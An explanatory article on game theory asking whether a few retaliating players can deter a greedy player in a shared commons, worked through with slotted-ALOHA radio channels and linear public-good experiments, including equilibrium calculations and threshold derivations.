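# Can a few retaliating players restore cooperation in a commons?

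## What is a retaliating player in a commons?

In game theory, a retaliating player in a commons follows the agreed rule for using a shared resource and breaks that rule only after detecting that another player has broken it. Economists, biologists and network engineers have studied such players because many shared resources have no outside authority to police them. They want to know whether a few retaliators can make overuse unprofitable while everyone else keeps following the rule.

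Ten devices sharing one radio channel are a small example of a commons. Time is divided into equal slots, every device always has a packet to send, and a packet gets through only if no other device transmits in the same slot. The devices cannot arrange to take turns, so each transmits at random, in a tenth of the slots on average. Engineers call this kind of scheme slotted ALOHA, and Park and van der Schaar (2008) analysed it as a game among selfish users in *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks*.

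Under the fair rule, each device gets a packet through in 3.9 percent of slots, because it must transmit (probability 0.1) while the other nine stay silent (0.9 to the ninth power, or 0.387). Together the ten succeed in 38.7 percent of slots. Another 35 percent are empty, and the remaining 26 percent are lost to collisions. Although this wastes most slots, a tenth is the best common rate for ten devices that cannot coordinate, because they would lose more to collisions than they gained at a higher rate and leave too many slots empty at a lower one.

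Now one device starts to transmit all the time. Its packets get through whenever the other nine are silent, so it succeeds in 38.7 percent of slots, ten times its former share, and the other nine get nothing. This shifts throughput to the deviating device without changing the total. As long as the other nine keep transmitting a tenth of the time, the total stays at 38.7 percent whatever the deviating device's rate.

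In *Behavior in a Shared Resource Game with Cooperative, Greedy, and Vigilante Players*, Griffin and Kesidis (2013) sorted the users of such a channel into three types. A cooperative player, or bystander, follows the rule whatever the others do. A greedy player breaks it whenever that raises its own payoff. A retaliator, which they called a vigilante, follows the rule until it detects a violation, then breaks it in response, here by transmitting more than a tenth of the time. If one of the other nine devices retaliates by transmitting in half of all slots, the greedy device's success rate drops from 38.7 percent to 21.5 percent.

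Griffin and Kesidis had practical reasons to assume that most players cooperate. The standard software for sending data over the Internet slows down when it detects congestion. Some developers have written versions that depart from the standard, but the great majority of machines still follow it. If all of those machines responded to a violation by violating the standard themselves, the network could stop working. Griffin and Kesidis proposed retaliation by only a few as a more measured response.

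### Why greed pays

A radio channel of this kind is a commons, or more exactly a common-pool resource. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) defines this as a resource that is costly to keep people out of and in which one person's use leaves less for the rest. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins also qualify. Unlike a fishery, bandwidth recovers as soon as use declines. This matters for retaliation because jamming a channel for an hour does an hour's damage, whereas fishers who overfish to punish a rival may have smaller catches long after the rival has given in.

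The users of a commons face a social dilemma. Each does better by taking more, but if everyone takes more, all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. In a 1968 article, the ecologist Garrett Hardin called this outcome the tragedy of the commons, and Dietz and colleagues trace the modern field of research to that article.

Game theorists call a single round of such a dilemma the stage game. Each player chooses an action, and the actions together fix everyone's payoff. In the shared channel the action of player *i* is a transmission probability *p*, and its payoff is its chance of success in a slot:

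$$\text{success}_i = p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

It is the player's probability of transmitting times the probability that no other player transmits. The model has no penalty for transmitting.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Ten devices that each transmit with probability one tenth are not in equilibrium. Unless another player always transmits, the product in the formula is positive, so a player's success rises linearly with its own *p* and it does best by transmitting in every slot. Park and van der Schaar proved that every equilibrium of this stage game has at least one user who always transmits. That user alone gets packets through, unless another user also always transmits, in which case nobody does. They judged the most likely equilibrium to be the one in which all users always transmit, since doing so never leaves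 a user worse off, whatever the others do. In that equilibrium, no packets get through.

Retaliation requires repeated play, because a player can respond to a breach only after it happens. In repeated play, the same players play the same stage game each round and can base their actions on what others did before. A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until a breach is detected and then punish, either for a set time or forever. This is demanding in a wireless network because, as Park and van der Schaar point out, users must keep track of past observations, detect deviations and coordinate their punishment.

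How much a later punishment matters to a player depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the player gives to the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, losing one unit ten rounds from now counts as losing about 0.35 today. If δ is 0.5, it counts as losing about 0.001, so slow retaliation does little to deter a greedy player.

### The linear public good

Experimenters, and many theorists, prefer a different stage game. Each of *n* players holds one unit and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pool. Every player then receives *m* for each unit in the pool, whether or not it contributed:

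$$\text{payoff}_i = 1 - c_i + m \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

The marginal return *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1. Since *m* is below 1, a player who contributes a unit gets back less than it gave, so contributing nothing is each player's best choice whatever the others do. Full contribution is best for the group, which as a whole gets back more than a unit for each unit contributed because *m* is above 1/*n*.

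Fehr and Gächter (1999) used groups of four and a marginal return of 0.4 in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. With each player's endowment scaled to one unit, the payoffs are as follows.

| Players who withhold | Payoff to each who withholds | Payoff to each who contributes | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
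| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | – | 4.0 |

A lone greedy player earns 2.2, compared with the 1.6 it would have earned by cooperating. If one of the other three retaliates by withholding too, the greedy player's earnings fall to 1.8, still above 1.6. The two who keep contributing fall to 0.8 each, less than they would have had without the pool.

### Giving too little and taking too much

Contributing too little to a pool is equivalent to taking too much out of one. Suppose all *n* units start in the pool, each player can withdraw up to one, and everyone receives *m* for each unit that remains. A player who withdraws 1 – *c* leaves *c* behind, and its payoff is exactly the formula above. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, ran both versions with groups of four. In one, each person held ten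 tokens and could give them to the pool, and in the other, the pool held 40 tokens and each person could take up to ten. A retaliator who gives nothing in the first version therefore has the same effect on the group as one who takes ten in the second.

People behave slightly differently in the two versions. Participants with no time limit gave 6.58 tokens on average in the first version and left 6.12 in the second. The gap is small, but Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) also found in *Reciprocity and the tragedies of maintaining and providing the commons* that, under identical incentives, low cooperation is more likely when a group has to preserve a good than when it has to create one.

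The equivalence is also limited mathematically. Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004), in *The Role of Rivalry. Public Goods versus Common-Pool Resources*, argue that rivalry, the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others, prevents a single game from representing both kinds of problem. The channel and the linear public good support this argument. In the public good, a player who withholds its unit always gains 1 – *m* and reduces each other player's payoff by *m*. In the channel, the gain from transmitting more shrinks as the others transmit more, and disappears once one of them transmits constantly. A lone retaliator is therefore much stronger in the channel, because it can cut everyone else's success to zero by transmitting in every slot, whereas a lone contributor who withholds in the public good can reduce each other player's payoff by no more than *m*.

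### Punishing everyone or punishing the offender

Suppose the greedy device transmits in half the slots instead of all of them, so that the others still get something through. A retaliator now raises its own rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance that it stays silent falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which cuts the success rate of every other device, greedy or not, by 44 percent. The greedy device drops from 19.4 percent of slots to 10.8 percent, and each bystander from 2.2 percent to 1.2 percent. The retaliator's own success rate rises fivefold to 10.8 percent, so an observer who saw only that round could not tell it from the greedy device.

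Untargeted retaliation means punishing others by overusing the resource or withholding a contribution, which hurts everyone who shares the resource. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) argue in *Think global, act local* that reciprocity works between two people but tends to fail in groups because a person who stops cooperating with the group harms its cooperators as well as its defectors.

Targeted punishment, such as a fine or exclusion, falls only on the offender. It requires a way to reach the offender other than through the shared resource. In two of Fehr and Gächter's four treatments, participants saw what each group member had contributed and could then pay to assign points to any of them. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings for that round by a tenth. In the treatments without points, participants could discipline a free rider only by defecting too. Hauser and colleagues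 used a gentler method, giving each participant two neighbours in a side game where a person could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18. Anyone who disliked a neighbour's contribution to the group could withhold that gift without affecting the rest of the group.

*Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) compares two similar tools for managing a network, one that charges users according to their transmission probabilities and one in which a device interferes with their use of the channel. A charge on each user's own rate is targeted, but interference is harder to classify. In Park and van der Schaar's model, a network manager jams the channel at one level for all users, but sets that level by a rule that responds differently to each user's rate. With a suitable rule, the manager can sustain any combination of rates strictly between 0 and 1 as an equilibrium. Jamming at a fixed level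 would only make the channel worse and give nobody a reason to hold back. Punishment that affects everyone can therefore deter if it depends on the offence. The manager has an advantage over an ordinary retaliator, though, because it commits to its rule before the users choose their rates and has no packets of its own to send.

### What "restored cooperation" could mean

"Restoring cooperation" might mean that the greedy player complies with the rule again, that total output recovers, or that the bystanders get their shares back. These outcomes don't always occur together. For example, a greedy device might give in and go back to transmitting in a tenth of the slots, while the retaliator doesn't notice and keeps transmitting in half of them. The greedy device then complies, and total output is 38.7 percent, the same as under the fair rule. But each bystander succeeds in 2.2 percent of slots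 instead of 3.9, because the retaliator is now transmitting more than its share.

Total output is an especially poor guide to cooperation in the channel, because one greedy device doesn't lower it. It would reach its maximum, 100 percent, if one device transmitted constantly and the other nine never transmitted. The total is a better guide in the linear public good, where each withheld unit lowers the group's total by *mn* – 1, or 0.6 in the four-player example. It therefore tracks how far cooperation has broken down, though it doesn't distinguish a retaliator's withheld units from a greedy player's.

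Dietz and colleagues treat efficiency, sustainability and equity as separate criteria for judging how people govern a commons, and it is useful to separate them when judging retaliators too. The bystanders' share is the most demanding standard because, in both models, if nobody does more than the rule requires, a bystander recovers what it had only when the greedy player and the retaliator both return to the rule.

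## Can one retaliator hold back one greedy user of a shared channel?

The smallest case has one greedy player, who transmits with probability *g*, and one retaliator, who transmits with probability *a*. The other *N* − 2 players are bystanders who transmit at the fair rate of 1/*N*. In *Good Behavior in a Communications System with Cooperative, Greedy, and Vigilante Players*, a version of their study under another title, Griffin and Kesidis (2013) gave the greedy player and the retaliator each a formula to minimise and asked whether their transmission rates would settle.

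Let *K* be the probability that all the bystanders are silent in a given slot, which is (1 – 1/*N*) to the power *N* – 2, or 0.430 for ten players. The greedy player's throughput is then

$$\Theta = g(1-a)K$$

The retaliator's is *a*(1 – *g*)*K*. Each bystander gets

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-g)K}{N-1}$$

which falls whenever either of the other two transmits more.

### What each player tries to minimise

The retaliator's loss has two parts:

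$$U_a = (\Theta - \Phi_0)^2 + \rho\left(a - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

Φ₀ is the fair throughput, so the first part measures how far the greedy player's throughput is from its fair share. Because the gap is squared, the retaliator also dislikes pushing the greedy player below that share. The second part measures how far the retaliator itself has strayed from the rule, and ρ sets how much that matters to it. A retaliator with ρ = 0 doesn't mind breaking the rule, while one with a large ρ hardly punishes. The formula does not include the retaliator's own throughput, so anything the retaliator gains by punishing is a by-product.

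The greedy player's loss is a product:

$$U_g = (\Theta - \Theta_0)^2\left[1 + \lambda\left(g - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

The greedy player's target, Θ₀, is the share of slots it would get by transmitting constantly while everyone else followed the rule, which is 38.7 percent for ten players. Its loss is the squared shortfall from that target, times a multiplier that grows as the player moves away from the fair rate, at a speed set by λ. The loss is zero if the player hits its target, and otherwise the same shortfall produces a larger loss the greedier the player has been. Griffin and Kesidis interpret this as a player who suspects a retaliator and eases off when greed isn't working.

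### How hard the retaliator hits back

Setting the derivative of the retaliator's loss to zero gives its best response to any *g*:

$$a = \frac{g^2K^2 - gK\Phi_0 + \rho/N}{g^2K^2 + \rho}$$

The printed paper gives the fair throughput Φ₀ as (1/*N*)(1 – 1/*N*)ᴺ, but the exponent should be *N* – 1, because a packet can collide only with packets from the other *N* – 1 players. With the printed value, a retaliator would punish a player who was following the rule. For example, with ten players and ρ = 0.001, it would respond to *g* = 0.1 by transmitting at 0.158, whereas with the corrected value it would transmit at 0.1. The paper's formula for two players is consistent with the correction, since it uses a fair throughput of 1/4, not the 1/8 that the printed expression would give.

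The retaliator can't observe *g* directly, so it infers *g* from its own success rate, which is *aK* times the chance that the greedy player is silent.

A retaliator's reluctance to break the rule (ρ) affects its response much more when the other player is mildly greedy than when that player is blatantly greedy. If the greedy player transmits constantly, a retaliator with ρ = 0.001 responds at 0.906 and one with ρ = 0.01 at 0.869. If the greedy player transmits at only 0.187, the same two retaliators respond at 0.46 and 0.26, a difference that determines whether play settles down.

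### Why the greedy player's response jumps

The greedy player's best response is easier to find after a change of notation. Let *r* be the rate at which it would have to transmit to reach its target:

$$r = \frac{N-1}{N(1-a)}$$

If the retaliator keeps to the rule, *r* is exactly 1, and the greedy player reaches its target by transmitting all the time. Once the retaliator exceeds the fair rate, *r* is above 1, which no transmission probability can be. The loss is then proportional to

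$$(g-r)^2\left[1+\lambda\left(g-\frac{1}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

and its derivative is zero at *g* = *r* and at two other points. The lower of these is

$$g = \frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{3}{N} + r - \sqrt{\left(r-\frac{1}{N}\right)^2 - \frac{8}{\lambda}}\right]$$

and the upper one has a plus sign before the root. The general formula in the paper omits the factor of 1/4, although the two-player version includes it. Without the factor, the greedy player's rate in the ten-player equilibrium described below would come out at 0.70 instead of 0.175.

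The loss has a local minimum at the lower point and a local maximum at the upper point. Beyond the maximum, the loss falls again towards *r*, which the greedy player cannot reach, so its best choice on that side is *g* = 1. Its best rate overall is therefore either full greed or the lower point, which is not far above the fair rate.

With ten players and λ = 10, the two candidates tie when the retaliator transmits at about 0.369. At full rate, the greedy player gets 27.2 percent of slots, 0.116 short of its target, and the multiplier is 9.1. At the bottom of the valley, where *g* is 0.187, it gets only 5.1 percent, 0.337 short, but the multiplier is 1.075. Multiplying each squared shortfall by its multiplier gives a loss of about 0.122 in both cases. The greedy player transmits all the time until the retaliator's rate passes about 0.369, then drops at once to 0.187 and moves closer to 0.1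 as the punishment increases.

Where the jump occurs depends heavily on λ. The retaliator only has to reach 0.19 when λ = 100, but about 0.70 when λ = 1. Even at that level, the greedy player in the λ = 1 case drops only to 0.72.

### When the rates settle

Equilibrium requires the retaliator to stay above 0.369 after the greedy player has backed off, and a retaliator with ρ = 0.001 does. Griffin and Kesidis found an equilibrium at *g* ≈ 0.175 and *a* ≈ 0.429, and the corrected formulas give the same point. Using the misprinted fair throughput would move it to *g* ≈ 0.170 and *a* ≈ 0.458. The table shows the percentage of slots in which each player gets a packet through.

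| Situation | *g* | *a* | Greedy player | Retaliator | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rule | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Greed without retaliation | 1 | 0.1 | 38.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium with ρ = 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.429 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

One retaliator removes nearly all of the greedy player's gain, leaving it only about 11 percent above its fair share, and the bystanders get packets through again.

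They still get less than they would under universal compliance, though. Each gets 58 percent of its fair throughput. Together the eight lose 13 percentage points, and the retaliator gains 11.4 of them. The retaliator ends with almost four times its fair share and transmits more than twice as often as the greedy player.

An equilibrium can be much worse than this. With two players, ρ = 0.01 and λ = 2, Griffin and Kesidis report a unique equilibrium, which their formulas place at *g* = 1 and *a* ≈ 0.75. The greedy player transmits constantly and gets 25 percent of slots, almost exactly its fair share, while the retaliator gets nothing. The retaliator has still nearly succeeded by its own measure, which depends only on the greedy player's throughput and how far the retaliator has departed from the rule.

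### When the rates cycle

With ten players, λ = 10 and ρ = 0.01, the retaliator forgives too quickly. It punishes full greed at 0.869, well above the tipping point, but relaxes below 0.369 once the greedy player moderates. The greedy player then returns to full rate. If the two take turns, each moving all the way to its best response, they cycle through four steps, shown here with the percentage of slots each player wins.

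| Step | *g* | *a* | Greedy player | Retaliator | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator punishes | 1 | 0.869 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy player backs off | 0.115 | 0.869 | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.6 |
| Retaliator relents | 0.115 | 0.123 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Greedy player returns to full rate | 1 | 0.123 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 |

The channel resembles a shared resource only in the third step. If each step lasts equally long, the greedy player averages 12.1 percent of slots, three times its fair share, and a bystander averages 1.1 percent. The greedy player comes out well ahead over this cycle because it wins so many slots before the retaliator responds.

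Griffin and Kesidis ran simulations in which both players moved only a tenth of the way towards their best response at each step. The rates still oscillated without end, and the size of the swings depended on the step size. The retaliator transmitted more than the greedy player when ρ was 0.01 and less when ρ was 0.1.

By these formulas, with ten players and λ = 10, a steady pair of rates with a moderated greedy player exists only if ρ is below about 0.0036. A steady pair also exists above about 0.373, but there the retaliator is too reluctant to reach the tipping point, so the greedy player transmits constantly. Between those values, a hundredfold range, there is no steady pair and the rates cycle. A designer who wanted a mild retaliator would probably choose a ρ in that range.

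### An equilibrium in mixed strategies

Griffin and Kesidis describe the cycling cases as having no Nash equilibrium, which is true of pure strategies, where each player settles on a single rate. However, Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that any game with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets has an equilibrium if players may randomise over their choices. The theorem applies here because both loss functions are continuous and each rate lies in the closed interval from 0 to 1.

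A guarantee in pure strategies also requires each player's payoff to be quasi-concave in its own action, according to 2015 lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. For a single rate, this means that the payoff has no dip between two higher points. The greedy player's loss has two low points with a hump between them, so its payoff does not meet this condition.

With ρ = 0.01, the retaliator in the mixed equilibrium transmits steadily at about 0.369, which leaves the greedy player indifferent between transmitting at 0.187 and at full rate. The greedy player chooses 0.187 in about 98 percent of rounds and full rate in the rest. Each round has to last long enough for both players to measure their throughput, because a player that redrew its rate in every slot would in effect transmit at the average of the two rates. The occasional rounds at full rate are enough to sustain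 the retaliation, because squaring the deviations gives large breaches disproportionate weight. On average, the greedy player gets 5.5 percent of slots and each bystander gets 2.4 percent, which is far better for the bystanders than the cycle.

However, nothing in the best-response process leads the players there. At the tipping point, the greedy player is indifferent between the two rates, so it has no reason to choose them in the exact proportions that keep the retaliator steady.

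### Why smaller steps can settle

Players who adjust more cautiously can avoid the cycle. In gradient play, each player considers only the slope of its loss at its current rate and changes that rate slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Griffin and Kesidis left a comparison with gradient play to future work, but their formulas are enough to calculate what happens when ρ = 0.01.

If both players start at the fair rate, the greedy player increases *g* and the retaliator follows until they stop at *g* ≈ 0.203 and *a* ≈ 0.297. The retaliator is then well short of the tipping point, and the greedy player could cut its loss by 44 percent by jumping to full rate. But it moves in small steps, and its loss would rise to a peak at *g* ≈ 0.59 before falling, so it stays where it is. A greedy player that starts at full rate stays there until *a* passes about 0.55. By then the peak has moved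 beyond *g* = 1, so the greedy player can lower its loss by steadily reducing *g* until it reaches the same local minimum.

*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) calls such a resting point a differential Nash equilibrium. Each player's loss there has zero slope and curves upwards in that player's own action, so no player can gain by making a small change alone, although a large one might help. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) warns that gradient methods cannot be expected to find global Nash equilibria.

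In this channel the limitation helps the bystanders, who each get 2.7 percent of slots, more than in the equilibrium with the harsher retaliator. The greedy player gets 6.1 percent and the retaliator 10.2 percent. Antoniadis, Fdida, Griffin, Kesidis and colleagues (2013) favoured small steps for a similar reason in *Distributed medium access control with conditionally altruistic users*. Such steps help players avoid being drawn into states where one of them captures the channel, or where several try to and deadlock it. The protection depends on the greedy player not knowing that it could do better at full rate, which a single trial would reveal.

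### A second greedy player

Surprisingly, adding a second greedy player can stop play from cycling. With ten players, λ = 10 for both greedy players and ρ = 0.01, Griffin and Kesidis found that play converged, although it cycles under the same settings with one greedy player. The retaliator still assumes that it faces a single offender, so it attributes all the lost throughput to one device and overestimates how greedy that device is.

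Working through the formulas gives about 0.175 for each greedy player and 0.379 for the retaliator. The retaliator assumes it has only one opponent and overestimates that opponent's value at 0.244, so it punishes harder than it otherwise would. The greedy players also interfere with each other, so restraining either one takes retaliation of about 0.31 instead of 0.369. Each greedy player gets 4.3 percent of slots, the retaliator 12.3 percent and each of the seven bystanders 2.2 percent.

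This isn't a general rule. Griffin and Kesidis note that other settings with two greedy players fail to converge. They also note that a second retaliator can be harmful, because each retaliator may mistake the other's punishment for greed.

### A greedy player that can leave

A mobile device can also respond to retaliation by moving elsewhere. Kotobi and Bilén (2017), in *Spectrum sharing via hybrid cognitive players evaluated by an M/D/1 queuing model*, extended the idea to cognitive radios, devices that sense their surroundings and adjust how they transmit. They divided the network into geographical cells. A cooperative device becomes a retaliator when its throughput falls below normal, since the drop suggests that a greedy player has arrived. If a transmission error caused the drop instead, the device returns to cooperating in the next iteration.

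Kotobi and Bilén simulated ten cells of five players each. The parameter for how aggressively a player raised its rate was 1.1 for the greedy player and 1.3 for the retaliator. The greedy player's throughput climbed after it entered a cell, then fell suddenly when a retaliator responded. The player then moved to the next cell and started again. A greedy player that could not move would have had only the first burst, which lasted about 17 time slots.

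The strength of the retaliation affects where the greedy player goes as well as what it gains. In cells of 5 to 45 devices, with the greedy player's aggressiveness fixed at 1.2, a retaliator that only matched that level let it stay and get a higher throughput. A retaliator at 1.5 drove it out, and the devices in the next cell lost throughput until one of them reacted. Strong retaliation therefore helps the first cell but moves much of the problem elsewhere in the network, because the greedy player gains again in each new cell.

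The simulated retaliator is not always temporary either. Some combinations of the two aggressiveness parameters lead to an equilibrium instead of a cycle, and Kotobi and Bilén report that the retaliator then uses most of the shared bandwidth. This stops the greedy player from increasing its rate but leaves the cooperative players without a fair share. The ten-player equilibrium above is a milder case, in which the retaliator had 15.2 percent of slots.

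Their conference paper on the same idea, *Introduction of vigilante players in cognitive networks with moving greedy players* (2016), reports better channel utilisation than with traditional collision-detection algorithms. Utilisation measures total output, though, so the improvement doesn't show how the bystanders fared.

### Does retaliation do the deterring?

All of these results depend on a greedy player that holds back when it is doing badly. A player that wanted as much throughput as possible would transmit constantly however hard the retaliator hit back, because, as in the one-round game of Park and van der Schaar, its throughput rises linearly with its own rate as long as *a* is below 1. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Distributed Opportunistic Scheduling* (2011) proves a similar result for stations that also choose which channel conditions are good enough to transmit in.

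The jump depends on λ. At the tipping point the greedy player cuts its own throughput from 27.2 percent of slots to 5.1 percent, while the retaliator's rate stays the same. All it gains by giving up four-fifths of its packets is a smaller multiplier. With λ = 0 there is no multiplier and no jump, and the greedy player stays at full rate. A retaliator with ρ = 0.001 then transmits at 0.906 and holds the greedy player to 4.1 percent of slots, close to its fair share. This removes the profit from greed but gives the greedy player no reason to stop, so every other player gets nothing and about 96 percent of slots are wasted.

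Griffin and Kesidis justify the multiplier λ by the greedy player's awareness that someone may punish it. This motive is reasonable, but the formula doesn't represent it. A player worried about punishment would consider how its own rate affects the retaliator's. The greedy player in the model instead takes the retaliator's rate as given and reacts to its own current shortfall, so λ builds the desired conclusion, that failed greed leads to restraint, into the player's preferences.

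A physical penalty for transmitting would be a better foundation. *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (2026) studies learning devices on a slotted ALOHA channel that receive +1 for a successful transmission and –1 for a collision. If silence earns zero, transmitting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one half, and a retaliator can push it below that. With equal rewards and penalties, however, a selfish device would never transmit on the ten-player channel, because a packet has only a 38.7 percent chance of getting through even if everyone follows the fair rule. If the penalty were half the reward, transmitting would be worthwhile under the fair rule, and a retaliator could remove the incentive by transmitting with a probability of about 0.23.

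That deters the greedy player even if it cares only about its own payoff. But the payoff is still linear in *g*, so the greedy player transmits either constantly or not at all. Once it stops, the model's retaliator goes back to 0.1, which makes full greed profitable again. A cost of this kind therefore replaces λ as a reason to back off but doesn't remove the cycle.

The retaliator has this power only under some costs. Antoniadis and colleagues charge each device in proportion to its transmission rate and value throughput by its logarithm, so extra packets matter less to a device that already gets many through. Without the altruism term in their formula, a device's best rate is the weight it puts on throughput divided by the cost of transmitting, whatever anyone else does. A retaliator could make such a device worse off without changing its rate, because interference multiplies throughput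 by a constant, which the logarithm turns into a fixed deduction. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* uses the same logarithmic measure, but its intervening device avoids this problem by making the level of interference depend on the users' rates.

Even a player that cared only about maximising its throughput would have a reason to hold back if it could foresee that full greed now would bring heavy interference later. It could then compare the short burst of 38.7 percent with what followed. The model of one greedy player and one retaliator leaves out this comparison because each player considers only its current loss.

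## How many retaliators does it take when the game is repeated?

A greedy player that looks ahead compares what it gains by breaking the rule now with what it will lose to retaliation later. The linear public good makes this comparison simple, because each unit a player withholds reduces every other player's payoff by exactly *m*, whatever the rest are doing.

A group of *n* players meets round after round. One is greedy, *k* are retaliators, and the other *n* – 1 – *k* are bystanders who always contribute. Everyone contributes until somebody withholds, and from the next round on the retaliators withhold forever. We assume for now that everyone sees every contribution, that the retaliators carry out their threat, and that nobody knows which round will be the last. According to *The role of decentralized punishment*, a survey of repeated games from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization,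 selfish players who knew which round was the last would all withhold in it, whatever had happened before. Nobody would then have a reason to contribute in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

### Deriving the threshold

While everyone contributes, the greedy player earns *mn* per round. In the round when it first withholds, it keeps its own unit and still benefits from the other *n* – 1, so it earns 1 + *m*(*n* – 1), which is 1 – *m* more than before. From the next round on, the *k* retaliators withhold too, and the greedy player earns 1 + *m*(*n* – 1 – *k*).

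A payoff *t* rounds from now has a weight of δ to the power *t*, and the weights of all rounds, starting with the present one, add up to 1/(1 – δ). Greed therefore doesn't pay if

$$\frac{mn}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 1 + m(n-1) + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\bigl[1 + m(n-1-k)\bigr]$$

The left side is the value of complying forever and the right side is the value of withholding forever. Multiplying both sides by 1 – δ gives

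$$mn \;\geq\; 1 + m(n-1) - \delta m k$$

and solving for *k* gives the threshold:

$$k \;\geq\; \frac{1-m}{\delta m}$$

The greedy player gains 1 – *m* in every round it withholds, and the retaliators take *mk* from it in every round but the first. The formula includes δ because of that one-round delay. It doesn't include the bystanders because the greedy player receives the same amount from them whether it complies or not.

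With two players and one retaliator, the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 – *m*)/*m*. This matches a familiar result for tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*, FAO shows that tit for tat can sustain cooperation between two players when the probability of another round exceeds *c*/*b*. In the public good, *c* is 1 – *m* and *b* is *m*. Adding retaliators multiplies the benefit that the greedy player could lose.

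### One fails and two suffice

With ten players, a marginal return of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.6/0.36, or 1.67, so it takes two retaliators. The greedy player earns 4 units per round by complying, a discounted total of 40. The table shows what it earns by withholding forever.

| Retaliators | First round | Each later round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 46.0 |
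| 1 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 42.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 35.2 |

A single retaliator can't deter the greedy player, however patient that player is, because it still gets 4.2 in each later round, more than the 4 it would get by cooperating. With two retaliators, the greedy player gains 0.6 once but loses 0.2 in every later round, which deters it if it is patient enough (δ of at least 0.75). With three retaliators, a δ of 0.5 is enough.

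### Why a longer punishment doesn't help

A single retaliator can't succeed even with a cleverer or more persistent plan, because there is a limit to how much harm withholding can do. In any round, *k* retaliators do the most harm if they all withhold. A greedy player that keeps its own unit then still earns 1 + *m*(*n* – 1 – *k*), since the bystanders go on contributing. Game theorists call this the player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can.

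The retaliators cannot push the greedy player below this payoff in any round by withholding, and they cannot start until the round after the breach. If the greedy player withholds forever, it therefore gets at least the right side of the first inequality, whatever the retaliators do. When *k* is below the threshold, this is more than it would get by complying.

A shorter punishment can work equally well, but only if it depends on what the greedy player does next. If the retaliators withhold for one round after each round in which the greedy player withheld, the greedy player loses δ*mk* to punishment for every breach, and the threshold stays the same. If they instead withhold for one round and then start afresh, even when the greedy player also withheld during the punishment, it gets two rounds of greed for one round of punishment. In the ten-player example, it then takes four retaliators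 to deter the greedy player.

### When the number grows with the group

The threshold depends on *m* and δ but not directly on *n*. If *m* stays at 0.4, two retaliators are enough in a group of ten or a thousand. *m* stays constant as the group grows when one person can enjoy the good without leaving less for others, as with a flood warning. A hundred contributors to such a good give each member ten times what ten contributors would, and each retaliator can still take 0.4 from the offender.

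With many shared resources, however, the members divide the yield. Suppose each unit contributed produces four units for the whole group, regardless of its size. Then *nm* is always 4, and the marginal return falls to 0.04 in a group of 100. The threshold is 0.96/0.036, or 26.7, so it takes 27 retaliators. The greedy player's gain has risen from 0.6 to 0.96, but the threshold is higher mainly because each retaliator that withholds now reduces that player's payoff by only 0.04.

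Writing *r* for the fixed total return *nm*, the condition becomes

$$k \;\geq\; \frac{n-r}{\delta r}$$

In large groups, the number of retaliators needed is close to a fixed proportion of the members, 1/(δ*r*), which is 28 percent when *r* is 4 and δ is 0.9.

| Group size | Retaliators if *m* stays at 0.4 | Retaliators if *nm* stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 13 |
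| 100 | 2 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 277 |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide for a common-pool resource. A few retaliators can still be enough in a large group if the resource is productive. With a total return of 20 instead of 4, a group of 100 needs only five. One is enough if *m* is at least 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53 here, but in a group of 100 that would require each unit contributed to produce 53 units for the group.

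If all the other members retaliate, group size matters much less. With *nm* fixed at 4, the lowest discount factor that deters a greedy player rises only from 0.17 in a group of ten to 0.24 in a group of 100. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) reports a similar rise in an evolutionary model, where the larger the group, the longer the game must last for reciprocal strategies to resist players who always defect.

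In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran an experiment that kept the required patience (the discount factor) the same across group sizes. They still found less cooperation in larger groups, and attributed this to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

### Who deters the retaliators?

The retaliators' threat applies to a bystander as well as to the greedy player. Either would face all *k* retaliators if it withheld. A retaliator that withheld for its own gain would face only the other *k* – 1. The retaliators therefore deter one another only if

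$$k - 1 \;\geq\; \frac{1-m}{\delta m}$$

In the ten-player example, this takes three retaliators instead of two. If there are only two and one breaks the rule, it faces just one retaliator, and the table above shows that greed is still profitable against one. A group with exactly two therefore depends on both keeping the rule even though breaking it is profitable.

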